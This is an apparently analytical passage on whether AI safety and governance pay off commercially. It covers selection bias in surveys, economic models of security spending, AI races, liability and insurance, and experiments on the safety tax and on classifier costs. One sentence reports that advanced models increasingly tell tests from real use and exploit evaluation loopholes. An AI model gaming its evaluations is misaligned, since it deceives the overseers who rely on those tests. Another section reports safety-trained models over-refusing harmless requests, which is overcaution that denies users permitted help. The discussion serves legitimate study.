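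Jones and colleagues then estimated the programme's effect in two ways. The first, which most earlier studies had used, compared participants with people who had access but didn't take part. The second compared everyone given access with the control group, and scaled the difference to allow for those who never took part. Both sets of results below are for the first year and adjust for other differences between employees.

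| Outcome | Participants against non-participants | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | $104 a month lower | $52 a month higher, not clearly different from zero |
| Visits to the campus gym | 2.2 more a year | 0.8 more a year, not clearly different from zero |
| Took part in a local running event | 2.4 percentage points higher | 1.1 points lower, not clearly different from zero |
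| Believed management put a priority on health and safety | 0.7 points lower, not clearly different from zero | 7.7 points higher |

An employer using the first method would have concluded that the programme saved over $1,200 a year per participant. The randomised comparison found no saving, and its margin of error was narrow enough to make a saving that large very unlikely. According to raw figures reported by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, 7.2% of participants left their jobs, compared with 15.4% of those who had access but didn't take part. This makes the programme look like a good way to keep staff. But 10.8% of everyone with access left, compared with 12% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

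The explanation is that, in the 13 months before the programme began, the employees who would go on to complete the screening and questionnaire had already spent $115 a month less on health care than those who wouldn't. This difference is the bracketed term in the formula. It usually can't be observed, but here the researchers could measure it because they had medical records from before the programme.

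Jones and colleagues adjusted for each employee's earlier spending, age, salary group and answers to a long health survey, but this only reduced the false saving from $137 a month to $104. The vendors' surveys have much less data for such adjustments.

Selection wasn't the only reason earlier results were more favourable. The trial's estimates ruled out 84% of 112 earlier findings on medical spending and absence from work, including nearly all of those from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues suspect publication bias, since studies that found significant savings appear to have been about three times as likely to be published as those with no clear result. A vendor can similarly choose which survey findings to put in a press release.

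Simple comparisons can also miss a real effect, as the last row of the table shows. Access to the programme improved employees' opinion of management, at least for the first year, but comparing participants with non-participants showed none of this improvement. One likely reason is that the offer itself impressed people, whether or not they took it up. A governance programme could likewise help a whole company, including teams that never use it, and comparing teams within the company would not reveal the benefit.

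The trial is relevant here because the method of comparing volunteers with everyone else gave the wrong answer, even with unusually good data. It studied employees at one university, not firms buying AI software, so it is not evidence about whether AI governance works.

### McKinsey on diversity and profit

The other case is closer to the AI surveys because it involves companies and a consultancy. In a series of reports starting in 2015, McKinsey found that companies with more racially and ethnically diverse executives were more likely to be unusually profitable. Among the American and Canadian companies in the first report, 61% of the most diverse quarter had profit margins above their industry's norm, compared with 41% of the least diverse quarter.

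In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, the accounting researchers Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce McKinsey's result. McKinsey would not share its data or name the companies, so they applied its method to 497 companies in the S&P 500. They found that 54.0% of companies in the most diverse quarter beat their industry, compared with 51.2% in the least diverse quarter, a difference well within the range of chance. They then tried other measures of diversity and performance. Of 40 tests, 37 showed no significant relationship, one showed a positive relationship and two showed a negative one.

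The companies and years differed, so this was not an exact replication. With about 125 companies in each group, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way. The result is therefore inconsistent with a gap as large as McKinsey's 20 points, but a modest gap is still possible.

The timing is a more basic problem, which no replication could fix. McKinsey compared profits from 2010 to 2013 with the makeup of executive teams in 2014, so any causal link is more likely to run from profit to diversity. In Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, Green says that companies with fewer crises have more time and money to spend on diversity. They may also have more to spend on AI governance.

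In a separate study with Sekou Bermiss, Green and Hand measured diversity first, then tested whether it predicted profits, sales growth and other results in the following year. It did in just under 5% of 270 regressions, about as often as expected by chance alone. Bermiss stressed that this was not an argument against diverse hiring, since diversity has benefits besides profit.

McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it stood by its findings and had always been clear that they showed correlation, not causation. Its reports did include that caveat, but Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote them, said in a 2018 television interview that diversity was "driving real business results". Databricks makes a similar leap when it calls governance tools "key drivers" of production. Both statements imply that acquiring one thing will bring about the other, but the data show only that the two tend to occur in the same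 companies.

### How much a large gap rules out

Defenders of governance can reasonably reply that if oversight usually stopped companies from deploying AI, the companies with the most oversight would have the fewest agents, but Schellman found the opposite. State of AI accepts that the direction of causation is debatable but maintains that a gap this large "can absorb a lot of noise".

The reply is partly correct. Since 78% of the firms with mature governance have agents in production, governance can have prevented at most 22% of them from doing so, however else they differ from other firms. The main weakness is that firms rated their own governance, and a firm paralysed by its reviews might not call its governance mature.

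Selection would also have to be strong to produce Schellman's whole gap. Suppose that well-funded, well-run firms have a 90% chance of getting an agent into production and other firms have a 10% chance, whatever their governance. For mature firms to reach 78% and developing firms 22%, 85% of the mature firms would have to be well funded and well run, compared with 15% of the developing ones. A difference that large is possible, particularly if successful firms rate themselves generously, but it seems reasonable to suspect that governance helps some firms.

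The gap is much weaker evidence about delay, because Schellman's figure measures only whether a firm has an agent in production. A firm that deployed one agent a year late counts the same as a firm that deployed 20 on time.

Firms that buy a tool can put more projects into production than other firms even if the tool sharply reduces their output. In the example of the 1,000 firms, suppose the tool halves the number of projects at every firm that buys it. Buyers would average 9.9 projects instead of 19.8, but non-buyers would still average 1.6. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its customers put six times as many projects into production as other firms. This advantage would disappear only if the tool eliminated 92% of buyers' projects.

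The correlations give good reason to doubt that governance stops deployment, but very little reason to doubt that it slows deployment, which is what most critics claim. State of AI wrongly treats these two claims as the same.

### Studies that could measure the effect

The cleanest solution is to assign the tool at random. With enough firms, this makes the two groups alike on average, so the bracketed term in the formula falls to zero and the remaining gap is the tool's effect. A vendor could offer its governance software free to 500 randomly chosen customers and compare their launches over the next year with those of 500 others. The comparison would have to include all 500 customers offered the software, even those that never switched it on. The vendor should also count incidents and abandoned projects, because a tool that speeds up launches by letting bad agents through isn't an improvement.

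Researchers have already randomised firms in a study of AI use. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field experiment on how companies find places to use AI in their work. The experiment involved 515 startups in an accelerator run by the business school INSEAD, according to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Researchers randomly assigned 255 startups to learn to search for wider uses of AI and 260 to a control group, and both groups received the same credits and basic support. The same design would work for a study that taught startups how to test and monitor their agents.

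A company that can't deny the tool to anyone can introduce it in stages. Imagine a bank with 12 divisions that gives an automated review system to four divisions in January, four in May and four in September, drawing lots for the order. From January to April, the first four divisions make five launches each, up from three in the previous four months. The divisions still waiting go from three each to four, perhaps because AI models improved. The estimated effect is (5 − 3) − (4 − 3), or one extra launch per division. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway.

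Two recent studies have used changes that happened at different times within companies, though neither tested a governance tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each software developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusts for changes over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. It does not compare adopters directly with non-adopters, because the two groups already differed. *When Less Is More* (2026) is closer to a test of oversight because it concerns a rule. A firm cut its target for employees' use of AI from 200 queries to 100, and its branches switched to the new target at different times.

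If branches don't switch in random order, this method assumes that those that switched early would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. A bank that gave a review system to its best-prepared divisions first would break that assumption. *When Less Is More* found no significant initial differences between branches that switched and those that never did, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

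The choice of statistical method can also bias the estimate. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) tested common methods on 5,000 simulated software teams, where the true effect of adopting AI was known. A standard method for data in which teams adopt at different times underestimated the effect on how often teams released software by 16%, because the effect grew over time. Better methods exist, and a 16% error is small compared with a selection effect that can show a twelvefold advantage where there is none.

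A test inside one company can measure how oversight affects speed, but not whether it wins customers. To test that, an auditor with a long waiting list could choose at random which AI suppliers to certify first, then compare the contracts that the early and late groups win before the late group is certified. Such experiments are plausible, since researchers have studied randomly assigned workplace safety inspections.

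Nobody appears to have published a study that randomly assigned an AI governance tool to firms, or to teams within them, and measured how many systems they deployed. Some experiments come close. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied only the structure around its use. Researchers can therefore test rules for using AI separately from the AI itself, but the rules in this experiment covered how people work with the tool, not who approves or monitors it.

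Judging by its description, the closest match is *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), a trial registered with the American Economic Association. It was to randomly assign about 2,000 employees of one large company to four groups to study how the design and governance of agents affect their work. It compares agents that draw on local knowledge, a centrally built agent and a standard AI assistant. The main outcome is the quality of the employees' work, so even a clear result would not show whether governance helps a company launch more agents or launch them sooner.

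## Economic theory: when safety spending pays the firm that makes it

Since nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the matter, it helps to work out what a profit-seeking firm ought to do. Economists have studied a similar problem in computer security, where a company pays now to make a costly incident less likely. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much it should pay. In the simplest version of their model, the firm chooses its spending z to make this total as small as possible:

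z + vL / (αz + 1)

Here, L is the loss at stake multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, whereas in the firm's sum earlier it meant the expected loss avoided. The term v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, so vL is the expected loss without extra protection. The term α measures how much protection a dollar buys.

Each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The firm should stop when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

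z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Suppose an AI company expects to lose $1m a year from incidents, and α is 100 per $1m, so the first $10,000 of protection halves the loss. The company does best by spending (√100 − 1) / 100, or $0.09m. If the same incidents also hurt other people, and the expected harm to everyone, including the company, is $25m, the best amount for society is (√2,500 − 1) / 100, or $0.49m.

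| Amounts in $m a year | Spending | Company's expected loss | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 0 | 1.00 | 25.0 |
| Best for the company | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Best for everyone | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Raising spending from $0.09m to $0.49m would prevent another $2m of harm but save the company only $0.08m, so the company has no financial reason to spend more. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) uses the same reasoning to argue that American firms may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity.

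In the middle row, the company's spending to protect itself also removes 90% of the harm to everyone, but only because the same dollars protect both the company and the public. A test that stops a shop's agent from leaking addresses protects both, but a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen may do little to protect the company, because the harm falls almost entirely on strangers. If the company's own expected loss from that danger is below $10,000, its best choice under the formula is to spend nothing.

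### Why the best budget is a fraction of the loss

In the example, the company spends 9% of its expected loss. With this formula, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, which it reaches when αvL is 4. Gordon and Loeb's more general version raises (αz + 1) to a power β of at least 1, and the ceiling becomes (β / (β + 1)) to the power β + 1. That is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. Spending is limited by diminishing returns, because cheap early measures remove most of the risk and further ones stop being worthwhile long before spending gets near the size of the loss.

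Gordon and Loeb found the same 37% limit for a second family of formulas, but the limit does not always hold. They assumed that a firm can buy protection in small amounts, with no fixed cost. If the only safeguard on sale costs $0.9m and eliminates an expected loss of $1m, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 90% of the expected loss.

In the second family, a firm may have sound financial reasons to neglect its most exposed information, because protecting it costs too much. In one case, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%.

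Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out catastrophic losses and the advantage of moving first. The firm in the model also has no competitors, which makes the model a poor guide to whether oversight gives a firm a competitive advantage.

### One provider and many clients

Tsoy adds competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several client firms that use it to compete with each other. They might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

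1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

At every stage, each company anticipates what the others will do later. A client's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training behind its version of the model. The cost with perfect training is a, and b sets how much accidents add when training is imperfect. A higher β means training reduces the accident cost faster. If β is 1, doubling the training halves that cost. Tsoy notes that this formula has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

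A safer model lowers a travel agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Each agency counts those customers as a gain and ignores its rivals' loss. Agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising their combined profit.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the clients' products are. With five clients whose products score 0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, cutting unit cost by a dollar is worth 2.3 times as much to one client as to the industry. If β is 1, each client wants about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximize the industry's profits. That is still about 3% less than would be best if consumers' gains from cheaper products were also counted. Even that standard leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

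More competitors can also weaken a client's incentive to invest in safety, because extra rivals shrink its sales and therefore its savings from a safer product. In the same example, going from two clients to ten lowers the amount of safety training each one wants by about a third.

The provider, by contrast, pays nothing in the main version of the model when a client's chatbot causes an accident, so it gains from safety only by charging a higher fee. But by the time it bargains over that fee, it has already paid for the training, and the clients keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and captures half the gain. Suppose also that its training is worth only the square root of its amount to a client, because it is less specific to the client's business. If clients also do some training themselves, the provider then does about a quarter of the training that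 would be best for the industry.

In this case, the clients do the safety work that the provider left undone, so the finished chatbots are just as safe. They cost more because each client pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the clients do no training of their own, any shortfall in the provider's safety work reaches the public. But the provider may not fall short in that case, because strong competition among clients makes them willing to pay more for a safer model.

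Tsoy also considers regulation. A minimum standard for the clients' products has no effect if they already meet it, while a standard above that level makes both the clients and the provider invest more. If the standard is too strict, clients may give up the model, or the provider may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

Tsoy's model is useful for quality checks, but it can't support a general claim that the market rewards safety. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, which rules out a safety tax (the loss of performance, speed or money that safety can cause). The model also has only one provider, so the provider can't lose to a rival. Most importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that decline smoothly with more training data.

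### When the winner takes everything

The best-known model of a race to build AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, n teams compete to finish first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

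A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

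s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety. With μ equal to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more hostility make disaster more likely, while a higher μ makes it less likely because cutting corners then matters less than skill.

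In the race model, safety is a handicap by assumption, because a team's score is its capability minus its safety. If safety work raised the score instead, every team would choose complete safety even if it cared only about itself. Software vendors claim roughly that testing and automated review help a team in this way. Both can be right, because the quality checks that vendors describe are different from the precautions in the model, which slow a team down.

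The model also includes no courts and no customers who prefer a safe product, and it assumes that coming second is worth nothing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, question in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) whether being first is always so valuable. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulation to become clearer. If those advantages are large, companies have less reason to cut safety for speed.

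They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't compete by skipping safety tests. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for a larger share of the harm from unsafe products. The companies still compete intensely, but above a minimum standard.

### When rivals can hold back together

Askell and colleagues describe the choice between care and carelessness as a game. Let p be the chance that a rival will be careful. A firm should be careful if

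p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Cooperation becomes easier when firms trust each other more (higher p), gain more from mutual care (higher a), lose less by being careful alone (higher b), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (lower c), or suffer more when everyone is careless (lower d).

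In an invented example, each firm earns a = 4 if both are careful and d = 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns b = 0 and its careless rival earns c = 5. Both firms are better off if both are careful, but each earns more by being careless whatever the other does. A liability rule that costs any careless firm 1.5 would lower c to 3.5 and d to 0.5. A firm would then expect to earn more by being careful only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the rule cost a careless firm more than 2, each firm would earn more by being careful whatever its rival did, so the rule would work even if the firms didn't trust each other.

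In theory, firms that care only about profit may slow down even if no penalty forces them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, so which one occurs depends partly on the firms' expectations.

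*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a shared catastrophe, however bad, has no influence on whether to wait or deploy, because it appears identically in every player's calculation and cancels out. The disagreement is about whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. If a rival will launch the same dangerous system next month, a firm that waits faces the same danger and loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, because its rival is behind and needs time to catch up.

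The two race models also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example with an enmity of 1, telling the teams how capable both of them are raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms sustain restraint less easily when they can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Frontier AI companies release new models every few months, so the second assumption seems closer to their situation.

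*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game under different levels of private risk. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, not with the level of risk. This is a reason to doubt that firms will slow down just because the danger grows, though the players weren't running companies and the risk they faced was private rather than shared.

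*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes spending on safety from slowing down. In its scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every company raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance to 54%. Making them follow a common, slower pace extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%.

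These percentages are based on assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. Comparing them still suggests that restraint could be worth far more to society than extra safety spending, but be much harder for one company to justify. A company that slows down alone achieves only part of the benefit because its rivals slow down less than it does. Audits don't slow the race in this model either, so the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 leaves its pace unchanged.

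### Safety that buyers cannot see

Even a firm that isn't racing competitors may not win customers by making its AI safer, because few buyers can recognise a safe AI system. Askell and colleagues start from the standard view that buyers will reward a safer product if they want one and can recognise it. An airline passenger can't inspect the plane's software, and a bank buying an AI agent is not much better able to check the agent's safety. The developer itself may not know how safe its system is.

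Suppose making an agent safe costs a supplier an extra 20, and buyers would pay an extra 50 for an agent they knew to be safe. If buyers can tell which agents are safe, a supplier earns an extra 30 by making its agent safe. If they can't, and half the suppliers are careful, buyers will pay an extra 25 for any agent. Careless suppliers keep all 25 but careful ones keep only 5, so some careful suppliers stop spending on safety. Buyers then offer less, and this continues until no supplier is careful and no buyer pays extra. Buyers and suppliers would both have preferred to trade safe agents at an extra price between 20 and 50.

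An audit can make this trade work. If a certificate costs 10 and only safe agents receive one, a careful supplier that sells for 50 and spends 20 on safety keeps 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. Real audits make mistakes, however, so a careless supplier with a chance q of passing can expect to earn 50q − 10. That is less than 20 only when q is below 60%. An audit that fails fewer than 40% of careless suppliers therefore gives them no reason to improve, even though every certified supplier could still advertise its certificate.

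The example shows why a firm can profit from proving to outsiders that its product is safe, even when safety alone is not profitable, and why the value of that proof depends on how hard it is to fake. Reliable proof is getting harder to produce for the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. Buyers would then have good reason to give less weight to a good test result.

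### Making the firm pay

Audits help buyers but do little for people who are harmed by a product they had no part in choosing. Liability can address that harm by making the company pay for it. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a company that had to pay for all $25m of expected harm would spend $0.49m on protection instead of $0.09m.

But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the $25m comes from a 10% chance of an accident that would do $250m of damage, and the company has only $40m. Its expected loss is 10% of $40m, or $4m, so it does best by spending (√400 − 1) / 100, or $0.19m. That leaves $1.25m of expected harm, compared with $0.5m at the level of spending that is best for society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a company whose losses from a catastrophe are limited to what it can pay has too little reason to prevent harm beyond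 that amount.

Insurance could close the gap or widen it. Suppose the law requires this company to insure the full $250m. If the insurer can see exactly how much protection the company buys, the fair premium, ignoring the insurer's own costs, is 25 / (100z + 1), in millions of dollars. The company then minimises the premium plus the cost of protection, which is the same sum society would minimise, so it spends $0.49m. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the company does, the company spends nothing on protection, because the insurer pays for every accident. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

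Actual insurers are somewhere in between. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways they can restore caution: they can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer's work, adjust the premium to the risk, or refuse coverage. Some have funded safety research. Insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout also cites critics who point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

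The company in the example would not buy this insurance voluntarily. With full cover, it would pay $0.99m, made up of $0.49m for protection and $0.50m for the premium. Without cover, its protection and expected losses would total $0.39m, because most of the damage would fall on people it could never compensate. Trout therefore argues that governments should require frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the companies might own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the research. The proposal depends on whether an insurer can price accidents that have never happened, and the example shows that a premium that ignores the company's precautions could make things worse.

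### Everyday failures and rare catastrophes

Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyer from those that hurt other people. Buyers who suffer from a faulty product can complain, leave or sue, so the market gives companies a reason to prevent small product failures. It gives them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that mostly harms outsiders. The Gordon–Loeb and Tsoy models, in which a profit-seeking firm spends a good deal on safety, both leave out catastrophes. They support the claim that reliability is profitable, but not the claim that profit will lead companies to prevent disasters.

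Fudenberg and Koh show that the risk of being ruined by a catastrophe can be enough to make profit-seeking firms slow down. But shareholders can lose no more than the company's whole value. A disaster that bankrupts the company and kills ten people costs them as much as one that bankrupts it and kills a million, so the fear of ruin gives them no reason to treat the second as worse.

Another objection is that the same work prevents both kinds of failure. A model that reliably follows its instructions should make fewer embarrassing mistakes and also be less likely to cause a disaster. Where this is true, outsiders are protected as a by-product, as with the 90% reduction in harm in the Gordon–Loeb example. But the company will still spend only as much as its own losses justify, and some measures, such as secure storage for a dangerous model or a long delay before release, do little for ordinary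 customers. How far catastrophe prevention overlaps with ordinary reliability is an empirical question.

Companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat the profit-seeking firm as a kind of worst case, and warn that expecting companies to behave that way can encourage them to do so. Employees and founders may accept lower profits for the sake of safety. That would increase safety spending, but it wouldn't show that the spending is profitable.

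The strongest commercial objection is that a serious accident at one AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation, driving customers away from every company and bringing strict regulation. Trout suggests this by comparison with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Each company therefore has a selfish interest in its rivals' safety, but is also tempted to let them pay for it, because the industry's good reputation protects careless companies as well as careful ones.

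Other industries have regulated themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice among their operators. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties, while Responsible Care has no such backing.

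## Controlled experiments on safeguards and inspections

Tsoy's model assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less useful, while the race model assumes that safety slows a team down. Researchers can test such assumptions directly by training the same AI model with and without safety examples, or by offering people two products that differ in a single feature. Both methods avoid the selection effects present in the surveys. Such experiments now give a fair idea of what some safeguards cost to run and a rougher idea of what buyers will pay for them. The best experiment on how oversight affects a whole business studied workplace inspections in California, so its lessons for AI are indirect.

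### What safety training does to ability

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI hired people to rate a model's answers, then trained the model to give answers that they would rate highly. The raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. The raters were standing in for customers, so a lower test score doesn't necessarily mean lower sales.

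Later researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several remedies and concludes that they reduced the loss but that a slight one remained.

People who train models usually use "safety tax" narrowly, to mean the points a model loses on tests of ability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open model that averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science but gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 test questions. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

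Training on short, blunt refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on refusals with long explanations lowered the score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the downside was lost ability. Training another model, LIMO, on the longer refusals lowered its score on a science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

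In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text written by other models or people. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task. On a smaller version of s1.1, this reduced the loss from 39 points to 9.

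Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training itself. Each step of training pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Call the push that improves safety g_s and the push that improves reasoning g_r. If the two point partly against each other, which means that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety push with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

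This removes the part of the safety push that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected push is (0, 2). The guarantee holds for very small steps, so it is only approximate.

| Experiment and model | Safety training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
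| | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| | The same refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| Sun and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | STAR-1, an earlier set of safety examples | 65.5 → 61.5 | 48.3% → 5.7% |
| | The corrected push | 65.5 → 64.8 | 48.3% → 1.0% |

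Within each experiment, models clearly lost fewer points with better methods. It is harder to tell how much the losses have shrunk over time, because the experiments used different models and tests. With the STAR-1 examples, the model Xie and colleagues used lost 17 points, while the one Sun and colleagues used lost only 4. Comparing the 39-point loss from February 2026 directly with the loss of under one point from November would therefore overstate the newer method's improvement.

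Some of the loss in usefulness also now comes from refusals instead of weaker reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested their model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The original model refused 4.7% of them, and the safer one refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3% but slightly weakened protection against harmful requests. The reasoning score of 64.8 appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since the safety scores match, so the 64.8 score and the 22.3% refusal rate may come from different versions. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, because the test uses only requests that sound dangerous.

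Sun and colleagues also applied safety training to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But that model dates from January 2025, and frontier AI companies rarely publish scores for the same model with and without safety training, so how much safety training reduces the capabilities of today's best products is unknown.

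### The price of a filter

A company can also leave the model as it is and put a filter around it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that read conversations and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Engineers write rules about what to allow, use an AI model to generate examples, and train the classifiers on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the protected model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

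Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made a series of changes that reduced the computing needed to run the filter. They first had one classifier read each answer together with the question that prompted it, which gave better protection but took more computing. They then added a first check that needs little computing. It ran on all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the better classifier. Finally, they replaced the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing, and it passed on only about 5.5% of traffic.

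| Filter | Computing, compared with the older filter | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older filter, tested again | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older filter needed about as much extra computing in this test as it had in 2025, the new one adds 23.7% × 0.035, or about 0.8%, to the computing required. That is a large reduction. Refusals fell less, by about a third, from 0.073% when the older filter was tested again to 0.05% with the new one. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the older filter's 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of more than seven times. Some of the remaining refusals were presumably correct.

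The new filter is cheaper than the old one, and testing gave no sign that the savings came from weaker protection. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the new filter, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. If the new filter failed at the old rate, they would have expected about four failures, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test therefore doesn't firmly establish that protection improved.

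A cheaper filter also doesn't mean that a company's total safeguard costs are falling, since the company may decide to block more. In June 2026, the cautious safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the cost depends heavily on how much a company chooses to block.

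Refusals matter commercially because users dislike them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reported an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining the refusals helped a good deal, but people who met a few explained refusals still rated the answers they received 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 among people who met none, a barely statistically significant difference. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A company that trains its model purely on user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to let it guess when it should decline.

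### What buyers will pay

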